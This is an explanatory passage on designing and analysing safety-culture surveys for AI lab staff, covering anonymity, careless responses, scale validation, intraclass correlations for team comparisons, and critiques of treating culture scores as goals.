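A company can invite the people it wants to survey, but they may doubt that their answers are anonymous. The FAA sent a unique link to each of 7,734 employees and weekly reminders to those who hadn't finished, so the system had to track who had finished. An outside contractor removed identifying information before the agency saw any results. AI lab staff would probably want a similar arrangement, explained in detail, because many of them know how easy it is to link records.

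The FAA let respondents name their own office, and some probably picked the wrong one. One office supplied 5.8% of replies but had only 1.0% of the workforce. If those shares are right, about 160 replies came from an office of about 80 people, though the staffing figures could be out of date. A lab that wants scores by team should have the contractor attach the respondent's team to each survey link.

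Careless answers are another problem. Beus and colleagues added five check items, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property", to a long online questionnaire. Only 562 of 1,505 people passed. These people were paid to complete 133 safety items, so a short survey at work should get far fewer careless answers, but one check item would take little time to answer.

Staff who don't trust their employer may prefer an outside survey. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works on protections for employees in the AI industry, developed one with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The questions cover which concerns people know they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which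 channels exist for disclosing them.

Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI uses other checks to keep outsiders out. It considers how each person reached the survey, looks for odd patterns in how they move through it, and removes contradictory responses. It also asks small factual questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. These checks seem sensible, but they can't exclude a former employee who remembers the answers. On the same page, AIWI also promises that it collects no metadata, then says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean two different kinds of data, but the people it most wants to hear from are likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

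AIWI tells staff that it will not compare or rank companies, so trying to make their employer look better or worse will have no effect. This removes one reason to exaggerate. It is also the only defensible policy for an open survey, because AIWI can't know what share of each company replied, and people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. However, a board can't use the results to see how its own company is doing. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published any results by early December 2026.

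### Checking that the items form a scale

Once the lab has collected the answers, it can test whether the items in each of the four blocks belong together. Safety researchers often skip this step. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of safety climate questionnaires with 7 to 81 items. It found that every study reported some measure of internal consistency, usually Cronbach's alpha, but a substantial proportion interpreted it without first confirming which items belonged together.

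A hypothetical example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose 12 of the 24 items measure whether leaders care about safety and the other 12 whether written rules exist. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.5, and items on different subjects don't correlate at all. The average correlation across all 276 pairs is then about 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.88. That looks excellent, but the total score combines two unrelated things. A lab with caring leaders and no rules could get the same total as a lab with rules and leaders who don't care.

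Da Silva and colleagues rated the methods of 20 of the 27 studies as inadequate, three as adequate and four as very good. These ratings are strict, because a study's rating for each measurement property is its lowest mark on any relevant point. Some of the 20 reused an established questionnaire without testing it again. Skipping that test is more forgivable in a factory, where the questionnaire was designed for similar work, than it would be at an AI lab using heavily reworded items.

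Beus and colleagues provide a better model. They used 333 people to choose 30 of their 133 items, checked the structure on 229 others, and then tested it on 595 employees of a defence company, where it still fitted well. They also asked 11 outside safety researchers to sort the 30 items into categories, and the researchers chose the intended category 83% of the time.

A small AI lab can't match this. With 144 replies and 24 items, it would have only six people per item, and splitting them in half would leave 72 in each group. Several labs could pool their answers, perhaps through a shared auditor, if they used exactly the same wording. Until someone has confirmed the structure, a lab should report separate items and blocks rather than an overall score.

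Factor analysis shouldn't be the only basis for choosing items. The three items about telling a manager, the board or an outside evaluator will probably correlate strongly because their wording is nearly identical, so the correlation is little evidence about safety. An item on pausing work might correlate weakly with the rest because few people have that power, even on good teams. Selecting items by statistics alone would then drop it, but the lab should keep it and report it separately.

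### Why the lab shouldn't rank its teams

Suppose a lab has 240 staff in eight teams of 30. Eighteen people from each team reply, 144 in total, and each person gets an average score from 1 to 5 on the "My team" block. Managers will want to know which team is best and which is worst.

The answer depends on two quantities. The within-team mean square measures how much teammates disagree. It is the sum of the squared distances between each person's score and their team's average, divided by 136, the number of people minus the number of teams. In this example it is 1.2.

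The between-team mean square measures how much the team averages differ. It is the sum of the squared differences between each team's average and the overall average, multiplied by 18 and divided by 7 (the number of teams minus one). Here it is 3.0. If the teams did not really differ, the two mean squares would be about equal, because the team averages would vary only by chance.

Researchers combine these quantities into two intraclass correlation coefficients. ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between teams. With k replies per team, it is

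ICC(1) = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within) = (3.0 − 1.2) / (3.0 + 17 × 1.2) = 1.8 / 23.4, or about 0.08

Only about 8% of the variation is between teams. The rest is between people on the same team, who may have different jobs, standards or moods.

ICC(2) estimates how much of the variation among the team averages is real:

ICC(2) = (between − within) / between = 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.60

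It is much higher than ICC(1) because averaging 18 people cancels out many of their individual differences. But 40% of the variation among the averages is still noise.

The teams probably differ, since differences this large would occur only about 2% of the time if they were identical. Ranking them is much harder. Each team's average has a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way, and two teams would have to be about 0.7 points apart before the lab could be reasonably confident which was higher. Eight teams make 28 pairs, and with an ICC(2) of 0.60, about six of those pairs would be in the wrong order, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. A manager could therefore be criticised for a sixth-place ranking when the team was really fourth.

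Even if all 30 people on each team answered, ICC(2) would rise only to about 0.71. Reaching 0.80 would take 48 replies per team. Beus and colleagues got an ICC(2) of 0.65 from groups that averaged fewer than seven respondents, because their groups differed more from one another (ICC(1) was 0.22). Nobody knows whether teams at AI labs differ that much.

The formulas also don't account for the 96 people who didn't reply. If 18 members of a team average 4.0 and the 12 who didn't reply would have averaged 3.0, the whole team's average is 3.6. An error of that size could easily move a team several places.

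The lab can still use the team scores to decide which teams to visit. The FAA released only results that covered at least eight people, and a lab should set a similar minimum. It should also check whether readers could work out a small group's score by subtracting one published result from another. Suppose a team's 18 respondents average 3.9 and the report also says that the 15 who aren't managers average 3.7. Readers can work out that the three managers averaged 4.9. Comparing managers with staff is safer across the whole company.

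### A low score lost in the average

A low score on one item is even easier to miss in a 24-item average than in DORA's six-item average. Suppose that 23 of the 24 items average 4.2 across the company, and that "I can pause my team's work over a safety concern without getting permission first" averages 1.8. The overall average is (23 × 4.2 + 1.8) / 24, or 4.1. That is only a tenth of a point below the average of the other 23 items, so a board that sees only the overall average could miss that most employees don't believe they can pause their team's work without permission.

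Reporting by block helps only a little, because the seven "I" items would average about 3.9, which still looks good. The lab should report the result for every item and choose a few in advance that trigger action whatever the average. Obvious candidates are the items on being able to pause work and to tell someone about a serious problem.

### Signs that something is wrong

If nearly everyone gives high scores, the lab may be safe, but the items may be too easy or the staff too frightened to answer honestly. Forsgren and Kersten quote the management thinker W. Edwards Deming: "Whenever there is fear, you will get wrong figures." A high average is more suspicious if few people replied or many chose "No basis for judging" on the items about senior leaders. The lab could ask an outside interviewer to talk to a random sample of staff and compare their answers with the survey results.

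If managers score far above their staff, the problem is more likely to be in the company than in the questionnaire. A reasonable threshold for "far above" is a gap of more than 20 percentage points, the University of Maryland's widest band. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* describes an FAA-commissioned report that found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its engineers, some of whom feared retaliation for reporting safety concerns. A survey that averaged the two groups would have hidden this disconnect.

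Scores can also conflict with records. Staff might agree that their team pauses training after an unexplained alert, while the logs show ten such alerts and no pauses. The lab should trust the logs about the pauses and find out why staff think otherwise. Perhaps staff never hear about most of the alerts. But Forsgren and Kersten point out that the records may be wrong instead. If engineers all report slow software builds and the system data shows fast ones, the system may be timing only part of the process.

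This comparison works only if the records are consistent. At one company Beus and colleagues studied, incident labels varied so much that two researchers had to classify every event themselves. The researchers also excluded incidents caused mainly by contractors, because contractors hadn't taken the survey. An AI lab that copied this rule could leave out its most informative cases, such as Anthropic's four incidents in an outside partner's tests.

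More incident reports can be a good sign, so the lab should decide which records ought to match which items before it sees the scores. Otherwise, someone could explain away a bad result as a good one.

### What a survey can still offer

Some researchers would object to measuring safety culture in order to improve it. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that a safety culture isn't a tool that a company can deploy. They draw on the anthropologist Susan Silbey, who complains that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people see as possible or legitimate.

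Kroll and colleagues' best example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, so the organisation's culture did allow dissent. But pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to raise a concern isn't enough. The organisation must also agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, and accept that it will sometimes lose money or time as a result.

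This is a serious problem for many survey items. For example, an engineer at NASA's contractor might truthfully have agreed that people could deliver bad news. Items about how leaders respond to bad news, such as whether they stop a release after a failed safety test, are closer to what Kroll and colleagues have in mind. But a survey can only record whether staff think such an agreement exists.

The paper also describes how a company can corrupt a measurement. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI lab that scored badly on a survey item about whether leaders delay unsafe releases could do the same by softening the item the following year. Keeping the wording fixed and giving the auditor the results of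 every round would make such a change obvious.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, which many safety researchers at AI labs would dispute. Their argument about culture doesn't depend on that claim. It is convincing as a warning against treating a higher score as the goal, but less so as a reason not to survey staff. They recommend practices such as giving critics real influence over decisions, and a company that tried this would need to ask the critics and their colleagues whether they thought it was working, because it couldn't learn that from logs.

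A lab with a low score still has to find a remedy. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) says that many attempts to change safety culture fail because they lack evidence-based strategies. At the invented lab where almost nobody could pause work, a poster campaign about speaking up would probably achieve nothing. Giving every engineer on a training run the authority to pause it for an hour would change what they can do, and the lab could check the logs to see whether anyone used that authority.

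The lab would then have to wait before judging the effect on survey results. Forsgren and Kersten suggest surveying software teams every four to six months, but Worthington and colleagues recommend every one or two years because improvements in safety culture may take up to two years to appear. An AI lab may release several models in that time, so it should repeat the full questionnaire once a year and ask the few critical items after every major release.
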